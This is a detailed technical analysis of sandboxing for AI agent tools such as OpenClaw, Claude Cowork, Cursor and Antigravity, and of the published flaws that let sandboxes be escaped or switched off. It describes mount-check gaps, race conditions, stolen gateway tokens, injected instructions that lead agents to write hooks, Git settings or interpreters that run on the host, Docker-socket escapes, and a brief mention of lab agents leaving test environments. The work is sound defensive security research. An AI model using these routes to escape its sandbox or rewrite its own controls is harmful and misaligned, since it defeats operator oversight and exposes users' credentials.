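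The sandbox covers shell commands and the tools that read and edit files. It covers more than Claude Code's built-in sandbox, which Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes as a sandboxed shell tool. Tools that send chat messages or change scheduled jobs work through the gateway, so confining the shell does not restrict them. NVIDIA warns that hooks (commands that run automatically on certain events) and local tool servers often run unsandboxed as well. OpenClaw faced this problem when it added support for OpenAI's Codex, whose own tools run in a process on the gateway's host. While a sandbox is active, OpenClaw disables several of these tools and offers a sandboxed shell instead.

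An operator might run the gateway itself in a container. To start Docker sandboxes from there, the gateway needs access to the Docker socket, through which programs control Docker. OpenClaw warns that access to this socket effectively hands over control of the host, so the outer container would protect the host much less than it seems to.

A virtual machine around the entire installation avoids this, because the Docker engine can run inside it too. Docker offers small virtual machines for running OpenClaw, with a proxy that can deny connections to arbitrary internet hosts. Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* describes running OpenClaw under gVisor on Google's cloud instead, without access to graphics processors. Either arrangement protects the rest of the host, but it puts the gateway's credentials and transcripts inside the same boundary as the agent's commands, so the operator still needs an inner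 sandbox to separate them.

### One configuration, line by line

The five-person company from the earlier example wants its bot to answer questions about documents and run small scripts on them. It could adopt OpenClaw's published restrictive configuration for Docker. The first four settings in the table apply to the sandbox in general, and the rest apply to the container.

| Setting | What it limits | A convenience that breaks the limit |
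|---|---|---|
| `mode: "all"` | No session runs ordinary commands on the host | Switching to `non-main` so that the administrator can manage the server by chat |
| `backend: "docker"` | Commands run in a local container with the settings below | Moving the work to a faster machine over SSH, where these settings don't apply |
| `scope: "session"` | Conversations do not share a container | Using one container per agent so that it starts less often |
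| `workspaceAccess: "ro"` | Commands can read the workspace but not change it | Switching to `rw` so that the bot can save corrected documents |
| `image: "openclaw-sandbox:trixie-slim"` | Commands find only a small set of installed programs | Using an image that someone built with a saved login inside |
| `readOnlyRoot: true` | Commands cannot replace installed programs | Installing packages in a running container |
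| `tmpfs: ["/tmp", "/var/tmp", "/run"]` | Temporary files disappear when the container stops | Mounting a host folder as a permanent cache |
| `network: "none"` | Commands cannot connect to anything | Downloading packages or calling a web service |
| `capDrop: ["ALL"]` | Commands have none of root's special powers | Restoring a capability for a network diagnosis tool |

The image itself supplies one more limit, a user account without root rights.

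Installing a package requires lifting three of these limits. The default image does not include Node, for example, which many JavaScript programs need. OpenClaw can run a setup command once when it creates a container, but OpenClaw's *Images and setup* explains that installing software this way requires network access, a writable root and the root user. These are container settings, so they remain in place after the installation. If an injected instruction led the agent to run a command the next day, that command would have network access and root rights inside the container.

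The administrator can instead build a custom image that already includes Node. The build needs network access and root privileges, but the containers that OpenClaw later starts from the image do not. The administrator must rebuild the image for each update and still trust the packages in it.

Credentials raise a similar problem. Many programs on the host read access keys from environment variables, named values that a process receives when it starts. Another edition of OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* notes that sandboxed commands do not inherit these variables from the host. A skill that needs a key therefore will not work until the operator passes the key into the container, where other commands may also be able to read it.

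The company may also want to use a bind mount to add a folder from outside the workspace. OpenClaw checks the source of each such mount twice. It first simplifies the path and compares it with a list of forbidden locations, including system folders, the Docker socket and common credential folders such as `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws`. It then follows any symbolic links (entries that redirect to another location) and repeats the comparison. The second check catches a link called `reports` that points to `/etc`, which the first would miss.

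The operator cannot turn off the forbidden list. But the list covers only well-known locations, so it would not stop someone from mounting a folder with an ordinary name that holds salary records. A mount is also writable unless the operator marks it read-only.

Editing the configuration does not necessarily change a container that is already running. For instance, if the administrator makes a mounted folder read-only, a recently used container can still write to that folder until someone recreates the container. The command `openclaw sandbox explain` prints the sandbox settings that apply to a session, and `openclaw security audit` reports when the configuration no longer matches a secure one.

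### Anthropic's three patterns

Anthropic uses a different kind of sandbox for each of three products, depending on where commands run and what the user can judge.

On claude.ai, the chat website, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The files exist only for the session, and the code can't access the user's computer, so the user has nothing to supervise. Anthropic's infrastructure and the customers who share it need protection, so most of the preparation before launch was conventional security work such as configuring networks.

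Claude Code has to work on the developer's own machine to be useful. Its sandbox uses Seatbelt or bubblewrap. Anthropic says that commands can read files, can write only inside the workspace, and have no network access by default. This is weaker isolation than a container with only one folder mounted, because commands may be able to read private files elsewhere on the disk. A process outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce the limits for each command, so an injected prompt or a tired user's approval can lead to a command running without those limits. Anthropic accepts this because it expects that developers can judge the commands.

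Claude Cowork does office tasks for people who may lack that expertise, so Anthropic chose a virtual machine whose limits do not depend on the user's approval. The machine can access the folder that the user selects and Claude's own settings folder, while the user's credentials stay in the host's password store. The selected folder can be read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete. The last option would prevent accidental deletion, a common mistake, although a command could presumably still overwrite a file's contents.

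Two of the virtual machine's six main isolation mechanisms operate outside its kernel, so they would hold even if the agent gained root rights inside. Anthropic originally ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, with no component outside that could grant an exception, but Cowork stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent loop to the host and left only code execution in the virtual machine. It judged the loss of security to be minimal, because the virtual machine still controls which files and networks the agent's code can reach. Isolation also prevents a company's monitoring software from observing activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but these do not replace live monitoring.

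Like the later version of Cowork, OpenClaw runs the agent loop on the host and the commands in a sandbox. Its default sandbox is weaker than Cowork's because the container shares the host's kernel. By Anthropic's reasoning, a gateway needs strong isolation more often than a coding agent does, because the people who message it are less likely to see its commands or be able to judge them. A developer who uses a private gateway at a desk is closer to the Claude Code case, so a process sandbox or container may be reasonable.

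### The form a guarantee can take

"The agent runs in a sandbox" is too vague a claim for an operator to rely on. OpenClaw itself describes its sandbox as an imperfect boundary. A more useful guarantee is conditional:

*If the kernel, the container runtime and the mount checks work correctly, and the configuration has not changed, then no process in this sandbox can read, write or connect to anything outside the stated set.*

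In symbols, let *A* be the assumptions, and let *R*, *W* and *N* be the files a process may read, the files it may write and the destinations it may connect to. The guarantee is then:

*A* ⇒ for every process *p* in the sandbox: reads(*p*) ⊆ *R*, writes(*p*) ⊆ *W* and connections(*p*) ⊆ *N*

In the company's configuration, *R* contains the image's files, the agent's workspace, the temporary folders, and the attachments and skills that OpenClaw copies in. *W* contains the temporary folders and nothing in the agent's workspace. *N* is empty. Adding a bind mount enlarges *R*, and also enlarges *W* unless the mount is read-only.

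This statement is valuable because it applies to every process, whatever prompted the command, so nobody has to estimate how often the model resists prompt injection. A better model makes harmful commands rarer but doesn't change the three sets.

The assumptions depend on the backend. With gVisor, the operator relies mainly on gVisor's code and less on the host's kernel. With a virtual machine, the operator relies on the hypervisor and emulated devices instead of the kernel. With SSH, everything depends on the remote machine's configuration. With OpenClaw, the operator must also assume that nobody has used elevated execution, because elevated commands run outside the sandbox.

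Some of these assumptions deserve more confidence than others. Anthropic found that widely used components, such as hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp, held up in its products, while the software it had written around them had flaws. This is one company's experience, but others can reasonably expect the same because attackers have tested the common components for years. This suggests paying particular attention to OpenClaw's mount checks, the code that starts its containers and the operator's own configuration.

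The guarantee covers what sandboxed processes read, write and connect to. It does not cover what the gateway does with a command's output, what other tools do, or how programs on the host use a file that the sandbox was allowed to change. Suppose an injected email makes the company's agent print a customer list with a shell command and then send it to a stranger with the messaging tool. This leak can happen while the guarantee and all its assumptions hold, because the shell command only reads a file in *R* and connects to nothing.

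An operator who reviews an incident should therefore first check whether a sandboxed process went beyond its permitted set. If it did, one of the assumptions was false, and the remedy is a software fix, a corrected setting or stronger isolation. If it did not, the operator has to reduce what the set contains or control something outside the sandbox. For example, a virtual machine would protect the company against a flaw in the host's kernel, but it would not stop the agent from deleting shared documents in a workspace that the administrator had made writable.

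## How the sandbox and its controls have been broken

The guarantee above holds only if the kernel, the container runtime and the mount checks work correctly and nobody changes the configuration. In 2026, researchers found released versions of OpenClaw, Google's coding tool Antigravity and Claude Cowork in which one of these assumptions, or a similar one, was false. Most of the flaws were in the vendors' own code or settings for starting, limiting or controlling a sandbox. In several OpenClaw cases, an attacker could switch off the sandbox and so didn't need to break out of it.

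### OpenClaw's own description of its sandbox

Clawdbot's *Docker (optional)* (2026), a setup guide from 4 January that uses one of OpenClaw's earlier names, described the sandbox as "one container per session (hard wall)". But the sandbox covered only the shell and file tools, and the guide warned that allowing the browser tool would break the isolation because the browser ran on the host.

By 8 January, OpenClaw's sandboxing page described the sandbox more cautiously, as "not a perfect security boundary" but one that materially limits access to files and processes "when the model does something dumb". The sentence was still there in March. One copy of the page from May lacks it, but the documentation for version 2026.6.9, from June, displays it in a highlighted note.

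The sentence is about a model that makes mistakes, not a determined attacker. Operators should expect more reports of sandbox escapes, but they can also expect fixes, because OpenClaw still treats an escape from an active sandbox as a vulnerability.

The shared kernel, the gateway's place outside the sandbox, and the bind mounts are all good reasons for caution about the design. Bind mounts bypass the sandbox's filesystem, as OpenClaw points out, so their safety depends on how well OpenClaw checks them.

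Published flaws also support the warning. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classified the 470 security advisories (published notices of flaws) filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026.

| Location of the flaw | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway's network interface | 121 | 25.7% |
| Connections to chat channels | 119 | 25.3% |
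| Filtering of shell commands | 77 | 16.4% |
| Passing of tool calls to the tools | 69 | 14.7% |
| The container boundary | 39 | 8.3% |
| Everything else | 45 | 9.6% |

The gateway's network interface had three times as many advisories as the container boundary. Similar shares were rated high or critical, about 45% of the gateway advisories and 41% of the container advisories. The counts partly reflect where researchers looked, so they do not show how likely each kind of attack is.

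### Container settings that OpenClaw did not check

Until February 2026, OpenClaw passed the operator's container settings to Docker without checking them. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute this to an assumption that only a trusted operator could write those settings. But a malicious plugin, a tampered configuration file or an agent session with write access to the configuration could also supply them.

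The most dangerous setting was the list of bind mounts, because adding the Docker socket to it could let commands in the container take over the host. OpenClaw's own automated test for bind mounts used the Docker socket as its example. Other settings could put the container on the host's network or turn off seccomp and AppArmor, two Linux mechanisms that restrict what a program may do.

The repair added 691 lines of code and removed six. Of the added lines, 208 form a module that checks bind mounts before OpenClaw starts a container. From this imbalance, Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that the isolation had been "entirely emergent from Docker's own defaults". That is slightly overstated, because Clawdbot already denied its containers network access by default in early January, while Docker normally allows it. OpenClaw had chosen some safe settings but did nothing to stop anyone from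 replacing them with unsafe ones.

Another flaw from February affected the sandboxed browser, which an operator can watch through a remote-desktop viewer. The viewer required no password, so anyone who could reach it over the network had full graphical access to the sandbox. In version 2026.6.9, the viewer has a password by default, and OpenClaw issues short-lived links to it.

The mount checks failed again in a different way. In July 2026, The Hacker News reported three flaws that the security researcher Chinmohan Nayak had found. One of them, GHSA-575v-8hfq-m3mc, had a severity of 8.4 on CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10. Mounting a folder *s* exposes some or all of a forbidden folder *b* in two situations:

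- *s* is *b* itself or lies inside it.
- *b* lies inside *s*.

According to Nayak, OpenClaw blocked mounts of sensitive folders but didn't check whether a requested folder contained one. It blocked a mount of a user's SSH key folder but allowed a mount of the parent folder that holds every user's home directory, including the keys. Mounting another parent folder exposed the Docker socket. OpenClaw fixed all three flaws in version 2026.6.6.

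It is unclear how this gap arose, because the repaired February code tests for both situations in the version that Suwansathit and colleagues print. A later change may have removed the second test, or the printed code may differ from what OpenClaw released. The documentation for version 2026.6.9 lists parent folders among the mounts that OpenClaw blocks. An operator who relies on this rule can request such a mount on a test machine to check that OpenClaw refuses it.

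The other two flaws, each with a severity of 8.8, were in OpenClaw's filtering of commands on the host. In advisories released the week before the news report, OpenClaw's maintainers wrote that the practical impact depends on the configuration and on "whether lower-trust input can reach that path". But Nayak told The Hacker News that an attacker with no earlier foothold could use the reported flaws to run code on the host, starting with an outside WhatsApp message.

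Both statements can be true. An attack works only if a stranger's message reaches an agent that can use the vulnerable feature, and the mount flaw matters only if someone can request a dangerous mount. A private gateway that reads nothing written by strangers gives an attacker few openings, but one that answers the public and has a shell is much more exposed. Adding a channel or tool can move a gateway from the first group to the second without the operator noticing.

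The Hacker News relays advice to upgrade, to sandbox every session except the main one, and to remove the shell from agents that serve chat channels. The five-person company from the earlier example already withholds the shell from the agent that reads customer emails. Its Slack bot needs the shell to run scripts for the staff, so the company depends on installing updates promptly to protect that bot.

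### Files that change between the check and the use

A correct check can still fail because of its timing. Suppose a program confirms that a path leads to a permitted folder and then opens the path. If another process redirects the path between these two steps, the program opens a file it never checked. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, a kind of race condition.

OpenClaw's connection to the OpenShell sandbox had two such flaws, both race conditions. Vladimir Tokarev, a researcher at the security company Cyera, found them along with two flaws in other parts of OpenClaw. Cyera disclosed all four in May 2026 under the name Claw Chain. The Hacker News gives two severity scores for each race condition. For the more serious flaw, one score is medium and the other is critical.

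| Flaw | Severity | Assumption that failed | What an attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44113 | 7.7 or 6.3 | A path still leads where it led during the check | Reading files outside the sandbox's folder |
| CVE-2026-44115 | 8.8 | The text of a command shows what the shell will run | Running commands that the allowlist did not permit |
| CVE-2026-44118 | 7.8 | A local program is honest about whether it acts for the owner | The owner's control over configuration and scheduled jobs |
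| CVE-2026-44112 | 9.6 or 6.3 | A path still leads where it led during the check | Writing files outside the sandbox's folder |

The chain begins when a malicious plugin or prompt injection runs code inside the sandbox, the situation for which operators install one. The attacker uses the first two flaws in the table to read credentials and other files, then poses as the owner. OpenClaw allowed this because it accepted an ownership marker from the connecting program without checking it against the connection's login. With the owner's rights, the attacker controls the gateway's configuration. Finally, the attacker uses the second race condition to write a backdoor outside the sandbox and so keeps access after the session ends.

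OpenClaw fixed all four flaws in version 2026.4.22. It now issues separate access tokens to owners and non-owners, and determines ownership only from the token. The usual remedy for a race condition is to open the file first and then check the open file, so nobody can swap it between the check and the use.

The race conditions let a sandboxed process read outside *R* and write outside *W* without any change to the operator's settings, so an operator who reviewed the configuration would have found nothing wrong. Monitoring might not have helped much either, since Cyera argues that each step looks like normal agent behaviour to conventional security tools. Operators who used Docker avoided the two race conditions, which were specific to the OpenShell backend, but the other two flaws were outside OpenShell.

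A simpler timing error is checking a path before following its symbolic links. Anthropic warns of this error in its account of Cowork, and Suwansathit and colleagues count eight OpenClaw advisories about files that ended up outside their intended folder through links or similar tricks. Following the links before the check fixes the error but does not remove the race, because someone may still change a link after the check.

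### Profiles that list forbidden actions

An operating-system profile can either forbid everything except the actions it lists or permit everything except the actions it lists. Google's Antigravity used the second kind with Seatbelt on macOS. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports that the profile left available some macOS features that let the agent run code outside the sandbox. The fault was in Google's list, which omitted those features, so Seatbelt did not block them.

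The difference between the two kinds of list grows over time. Let *U* be everything that the operating system lets a program do, *D* a denylist and *L* an allowlist:

- With a denylist, the program can do everything in *U* ∖ *D*.
- With an allowlist, the program can do everything in *U* ∩ *L*.

When a macOS update adds a feature to *U*, the denylist permits it until someone notices and adds it to *D*, while the allowlist blocks it until someone adds it to *L*. If the maintainers overlook the feature, the denylist leaves an opening, whereas the allowlist breaks a program and users will probably report the problem. Cohen and colleagues add that an agent weakens denylists further, because a model can retry, adapt and combine features in ways the maintainers did not foresee.

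Google accepted the report as a valid vulnerability but lowered its rating. It considered the flaw difficult to exploit because an attacker would need to deceive the user or get them to trust a code repository with hidden instructions. The rating therefore reflects how often an attack is likely to reach the sandbox. But operators need a sandbox to hold after the model has followed hidden instructions, and coding agents routinely open other people's repositories. Cohen and colleagues work for Pillar Security, which sells protection for such agents, so they have an interest in the flaw being seen as severe. Their overview lists fixes for the flaws they found in Cursor and Codex, but for this one it gives only Google's classification. Most of their other findings concern files that programs on the host later trust, so the agent did not need to leave its sandbox.

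OpenClaw's mount rules began as a denylist too, which is why one missing test exposed so much. Version 2026.6.9 also checks each mount against a list of allowed source folders. If the company keeps all its shared documents in one folder and allows only that folder, a mount of someone's home directory fails even if the denylist doesn't cover it.

### Turning the sandbox off from outside

The flaws above let an attacker get past the sandbox's limits. An attacker who controls the gateway doesn't need such a flaw, because they can tell OpenClaw to run commands outside the sandbox.

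The first widely reported case was CVE-2026-25253, with a severity of 8.8. OpenClaw's web control page accepted a gateway address from a link and automatically sent the operator's access token to that address. The gateway also did not check which website a connection came from. If the operator visited a malicious page, the attacker could steal the token and use it to log in to the gateway through the operator's browser. Restricting the gateway to connections from the same machine did not help, because the browser was on that machine.

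The token carried administrator rights, so the attacker could switch off approval prompts and run shell commands on the host instead of in the container. Mav Levin of the security company depthfirst, who discovered the flaw, told The Hacker News that the sandbox and guardrails were designed to contain a model that acts maliciously, for instance after a prompt injection. He added that they don't limit the damage from this flaw, though users might expect them to. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29.

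Levin's point also explains why a stronger sandbox would have made no difference. If the company had used virtual machines instead of containers, the attacker could have changed the setting that sends commands to the host just as easily. The sandbox's guarantee formally holds even after such an attack, because it covers only processes in the sandbox and the attacker's commands run on the host.

#### Trusting whatever is local

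A month later, the company Oasis Security found another way for a website to take over the gateway and named the attack ClawJacked. This time the gateway had a password, but OpenClaw did not limit how quickly a program on the same machine could guess it, and it automatically approved new devices that connected from that machine. A web page in the operator's browser counted as local in both cases, so it could take full control of the agent and read the gateway's configuration and logs. The Hacker News reports that OpenClaw released a fix, version 2026.2.25, in less than 24 hours.

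The ownership flaw in Claw Chain involved the same misplaced trust in local programs. Anthropic made a related mistake in Claude Code. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, it received reports of three flaws that let a project folder run code before the developer had agreed to trust the folder. In the clearest case, Claude Code read the project's settings at startup and ran a command from them. It now waits for the developer's answer before using such settings. Anthropic advises others to treat opening a project, loading its configuration and accepting local connections as cautiously as requests from the internet.

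Attackers could use a different kind of false identity to pass OpenClaw's checks on chat senders. Suwansathit and colleagues count 13 advisories in which OpenClaw recognized approved people by a display name or username. On the chat service Nextcloud Talk, any user could pass the check by adopting an approved person's display name. On Telegram, a stranger could gain access to the bot by taking a username that an approved person had given up. OpenClaw now requires permanent account identifiers on these services, and the command `openclaw doctor --fix` converts old Telegram entries. An operator who set up an allowlist in early 2026 should check that it contains identifiers, not names.

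A milder flaw let outsiders write text into the logs of gateways that were open to the internet. The agent reads its own logs when troubleshooting, so that text could work as an indirect prompt injection. The company Eye Security thought this could mislead the agent or make it disclose data, but did not expect an instant takeover. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.13.

#### When the model can reach the controls

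Levin distinguishes attacks by the model, which the sandbox should contain, from attacks on the gateway, which the sandbox was not built to stop. Two further flaws show that a manipulated model could also attack the gateway.

Suwansathit and colleagues build the first attack by combining flaws from separate advisories rated moderate or high. A tool call could specify which gateway OpenClaw contacted, and OpenClaw did not check the address, so a manipulated model could make it send its access token to an attacker's server. With the token, the attacker could rewrite the stored list of approved commands and run one of the new entries on the host. OpenClaw now accepts only local addresses and the remote gateway that the operator has configured, and it has closed the route for changing approvals. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that fixing flaws one at a time will keep missing such combinations,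 because no single component in OpenClaw has information about the whole path from the model's tool call to the shell.

The second flaw was in the guard meant to stop an OpenClaw agent from changing sensitive settings through the tool that lets it configure the gateway. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), the guard used a handwritten denylist, and developers did not add all the new sensitive settings to it. A manipulated model could therefore change settings for command execution, network traffic, credential forwarding or the operator's policies, and the changes survived a restart.

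Only sessions with the owner's rights could use this tool, but OpenClaw still rated the flaw as high severity because those rights belong to a person, and the model is "not a trusted principal" even when it works for that person. The fix replaced the denylist with an allowlist. An agent may now change only a few settings for prompts, models and when the bot reacts to mentions, and the guard refuses everything else. The flaw was the same denylist problem as in Antigravity, but it involved OpenClaw's own settings instead of macOS features.

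The fix arrived in version 2026.4.23, one release after the fix for Claw Chain, so operators who upgraded only to 2026.4.22 in response to the Claw Chain reports still had the weak guard.

#### Limiting the damage from a takeover

OpenClaw prevents one kind of silent fallback to the host. If a command is explicitly set to run in the sandbox and the operator has not configured one, the command fails instead of running on the host. This does not protect against someone who has changed the setting so that commands run on the host.

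OpenClaw suggests detecting such a change by connecting an alarm to `openclaw security audit`, whose findings have fixed identifiers. But an attacker who controls the host could falsify the report. The company's administrator would do better to keep a copy of the approved configuration on another machine and compare the host's configuration with it from there.

Microsoft's security researchers go further and recommend isolating the gateway itself. They advise organizations to treat OpenClaw as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and to keep it off ordinary workstations. If an organization has to evaluate it, they recommend a dedicated virtual machine or separate computer, accounts with few rights, non-sensitive data, continuous monitoring and a plan for rebuilding the system. An attacker who took over the gateway would still get the bot's accounts and conversations, but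 not the files on an employee's laptop.

### Two attacks on Claude Cowork

Cowork already runs the agent's code in a virtual machine. In July 2026, researchers published two attacks on it that differ in where the attacker starts.

The security company Armadin found an attack on Cowork for Windows that starts from a program already running on the user's computer. That program could make Cowork's service run commands as root in the virtual machine, then escape the inner sandbox into the rest of the virtual machine. A second weakness let it replace the list of permitted internet domains with one that allows every domain. Armadin confirmed the attack against Claude Desktop version 1.9255.2.0. According to SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026), Anthropic does not consider this a security issue because the attacker must already be able to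 run code on the host.

Anthropic's reply is sound as far as the agent is concerned. The virtual machine exists to stop code from getting out to the host, and Armadin's program moves from the host into the virtual machine. A program on the host can usually read the user's files without Cowork. The attack still matters to a company's security team because, as the previous section explained, monitoring software on the host cannot inspect Cowork's virtual machine. An intruder could hide there with an unrestricted internet connection. SC Media notes that the disclosure raises this concern about visibility.

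The second attack, SharedRoot, goes from the agent to the host. Researchers at Accomplish AI ran Cowork on a Mac and gave it access to a single folder. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that they used a Linux kernel flaw to gain root access inside the virtual machine. From there, a writable mount exposed the entire host, including SSH keys and cloud credentials. Techzine adds that the agent could also modify files outside the assigned folder.

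This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of Cowork, in which the virtual machine has access only to the selected folder and Claude's settings folder. Most likely, the Mac shared much more with the virtual machine and relied on the virtual machine's own kernel to hide the rest from the agent. Once the agent had root rights, that kernel could no longer hide anything. In that case, the virtual machine protected the user's files little better than a container would, because a flaw in a single kernel was enough to expose them.

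Accomplish AI estimates that about 500,000 Mac users who ran Cowork locally before an Anthropic update were potentially vulnerable. *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes Anthropic's response as a partial mitigation. AI laboratories' own agents also left the environments meant to contain them during tests in 2026.

### How well standard components have held up

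Anthropic found hypervisors, seccomp and gVisor dependable in its products, but not the code it had written around them. Its most consequential failure was in its own proxy for controlling network traffic. Anthropic published this account before Armadin and Accomplish AI published their attacks, since Willison (2026) linked to it on 30 May.

Most of the cases here support it. OpenClaw's developers wrote the mount checks, the control page and the configuration guard. Google wrote the Antigravity profile, and Seatbelt enforced it. Armadin's attack went through Anthropic's own service for running commands. None of these cases required a flaw in Docker, Seatbelt or a hypervisor.

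This evidence is biased, however, because the 470 advisories were all filed against OpenClaw. People report flaws in the Linux kernel or Docker to those projects, so such a flaw would not appear in the collection even if it let an agent escape OpenClaw's sandbox. Researchers also tend to look first where flaws are easiest to find, and a year-old gateway is an easier target than a hypervisor.

SharedRoot is the clearest counterexample, though only a partial one. It required a flaw in the Linux kernel, a standard component that thousands of people have examined, but Anthropic's list of dependable components does not include that kernel. The flaw gave the researchers control of the virtual machine, but the attack did not break the hypervisor. They gained control of the user's files only because of the mount Anthropic chose.

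Anthropic's claim is therefore a reasonable guide to what an operator should examine first, namely mounts, settings and the vendor's own checks, but a poor reason to assume that the kernel will withstand an attack. Operators can compare sandboxes by what an attacker would reach with one working kernel exploit. With OpenClaw's default container, the attacker would reach the host. With a virtual machine that the host restricts to a single folder, the attacker would reach that folder and whatever the virtual machine can reach over the network.

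## When the sandbox holds but the host trusts what the agent wrote

An attacker who manipulates a sandboxed agent may be able to reach the host without a kernel exploit. Sandboxed commands can usually write some files, and programs outside the sandbox may later run those files or follow instructions in them. The sandbox's guarantee still holds, because every sandboxed process reads, writes and connects only where the operator allowed it.

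Much of the evidence comes from the security company Pillar. Cohen and colleagues summarize its series on sandbox escapes, for which Pillar's researchers tested the coding tools Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Pillar has an especially direct commercial interest in these results, because its product records which programs outside the sandbox read files that an agent wrote. But other companies have found the same weakness. According to Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI*, the security company Cymulate described a similar method earlier in 2026.

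### Direct execution, workspace writes and host trust

Cohen and colleagues divide a sandbox's boundary into three layers. *Direct execution* is what the agent's own processes can run. *Workspace writes* are the files the agent can create or change. *Host trust* is what programs outside the sandbox later do with those files. The sandbox controls direct execution and workspace writes, but host trust depends on every editor, extension and background service that reads the workspace.

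Let *S* be everything that sandboxed processes can do themselves. Let *H* be the programs outside the sandbox that run or obey something a sandboxed process can write or send to them, and let auth(*h*) be everything that program *h* may do. An attacker who controls the agent can then do at most:

*S* ∪ ⋃ auth(*h*), for all *h* in *H*

If a program in *H* can write files that another program runs, the second program belongs in *H* too. The guarantee from the earlier section limits only *S*. Replacing a container with a virtual machine makes that limit more reliable but does not change *H*. For example, a command that can write only to a project folder has a small *S*, but if the developer's editor runs a file from that folder, the attacker can use the developer's account.

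### Project files that act as code

Developers have long used project files to automate building and testing. Until recently, people wrote these files and colleagues could review them. Now an instruction hidden in a document can cause an agent to write them.

Antigravity is based on Microsoft's VS Code editor, which can run a project's tasks automatically when someone opens the folder. Antigravity's Secure Mode prevented the agent from changing Git's folder and several sensitive editor settings files, but its denylist omitted the file that defines tasks. Lisichkin (2026), in *A time bomb in .vscode*, got the agent to write a task and allow it to run without a prompt. The task ran only after the user restarted the editor and reopened the project, but it then ran outside the sandbox with the user's rights.

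Cursor had a similar gap in its handling of hooks, the commands that run automatically on certain events. For compatibility, it also accepted hook files in Claude Code's format. Cohen (2026), in *The hook was already in the workspace*, found that the agent could write such a file and that Cursor ran its command outside the sandbox, without asking for approval, when the agent's turn ended. Cohen blames a common oversight in which developers protect their own product's settings but assume that support for another tool's format is harmless. Hook files in either format can start commands, so Cohen wants both to have the same protection. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48124* (2026), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, lists persistence across turns among the possible effects.

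Git, which tracks changes to files, keeps settings for each project, and one of them names a helper program that reports which files have changed. Cursor blocked changes to the settings file at its usual path, but Git lets a project keep its settings in a folder with another name. Cohen (2026) used such a folder in *Git directories do not have to be called .git*. Cursor's Git extension detected the new project and ran Git on it outside the sandbox, and Git started the attacker's helper program.

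The last case involves Python projects, which often have a *virtual environment*, a folder with its own Python interpreter and packages. Cursor's Python extension searches the workspace for these environments and runs each interpreter to learn its version. In *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it*, Lisichkin (2026) replaced the interpreter with a script, which the extension then ran outside the sandbox. The extension recognizes an environment by the files it contains, so blocking the usual folder names would not have helped. Lisichkin confirmed this with folders whose names suggested stored data.

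| What the agent could write | What ran it outside the sandbox | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Editor tasks in Antigravity | The editor, when the user reopened the project | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |
| Hook files in Cursor | Cursor's hook system, at the end of a turn | Fixed in version 3.0.0, with a severity of 8.5 |
| Git settings in Cursor | Git, started by an editor extension | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
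| A Python interpreter in Cursor | The Python extension, when it searched for environments | Fixed, with a published advisory |

As with the Seatbelt profile, an allowlist of files that the agent may write would be safer than a longer denylist. Lisichkin argues that even an allowlist does not address the cause, which is that the editor automatically runs settings an agent has written. Cohen proposes running hooks under the same sandbox as the agent's commands, or at least having the editor ask for approval and show both the command and the file it came from. For Git, Cohen recommends switching off the helper program while the editor looks for projects, and asking the user before trusting a new one.

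These repairs cover files that run automatically, but they can't cover ordinary source code, which a coding agent has to write and a developer will eventually run. If a developer runs the agent's tests on a laptop without reading them, the tests have the same access as a malicious hook would.

The Git problem also affected agents other than Cursor. Grith, a security vendor, reports that Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security published eight findings in seven coding agents on 1 September 2026, all based on the same Git setting, `core.fsmonitor`. One of the seven agents was Hermes Agent, the gateway whose security policy an earlier section compared with OpenClaw's. Four of the eight findings were still unpatched at publication. Grith tested a hostile settings file that arrived with a project and found that a widely cited Git safeguard from 2022 did not stop it. Overriding `core.fsmonitor` with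 an empty value stopped it, and Claude Code does this every time it runs Git.

### Docker as a second place to run commands

A sandboxed process can also request actions from a program outside the sandbox, without leaving a file behind. Docker's background service, or daemon, starts containers when other programs request them. As AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026) points out, Docker's documentation warns that only trusted users should control this daemon, because it can share any host folder with a container. AI-Jail, a sandbox tool, therefore keeps access to Docker off unless the user turns it on after a warning.

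Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI all used macOS sandbox profiles that forbid everything except listed actions, so they did not have the flaw described earlier in Antigravity's profile. But *One Docker socket to rule them all* (Lisichkin, 2026) found that agents in all three could contact the Docker daemon if the user had enabled network access. The daemon could start a container with access to the user's home directory, including SSH keys and other credentials, even though the agent's own processes still wrote only to permitted folders.

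The three vendors gave different answers to nearly identical reports:

- **Cursor** agreed that this was a high-severity flaw and fixed it.
- **OpenAI** paid a reward and agreed that the behaviour was unintended, but classified the report as informational and declined to assign a CVE number. It said that Codex's current permissions deny access to such sockets unless the user allows it.
- **Google's Gemini CLI team** did not consider it a bug because its documentation describes the risk.

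Cohen and colleagues list the finding as fixed, but by Lisichkin's account only Cursor has fixed it. OpenAI's answer is reasonable for users who have never allowed access to the Docker socket. It is less helpful for those who allow Docker so that the agent can run a project's tests, because that permission gives the agent much more access than the tests require. Gemini CLI users have to block the socket or keep Docker off the machine.

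OpenClaw's default container is less exposed, because it has no network and OpenClaw does not allow the Docker socket to be mounted. The SSH backend needs a separate check, because if the account on the remote machine has permission to use Docker, the agent's commands can take control of the whole machine. Any other service the sandbox can reach needs the same check, such as a build server or a cloud program that is already logged in.

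### Google's rating and Pillar's answer

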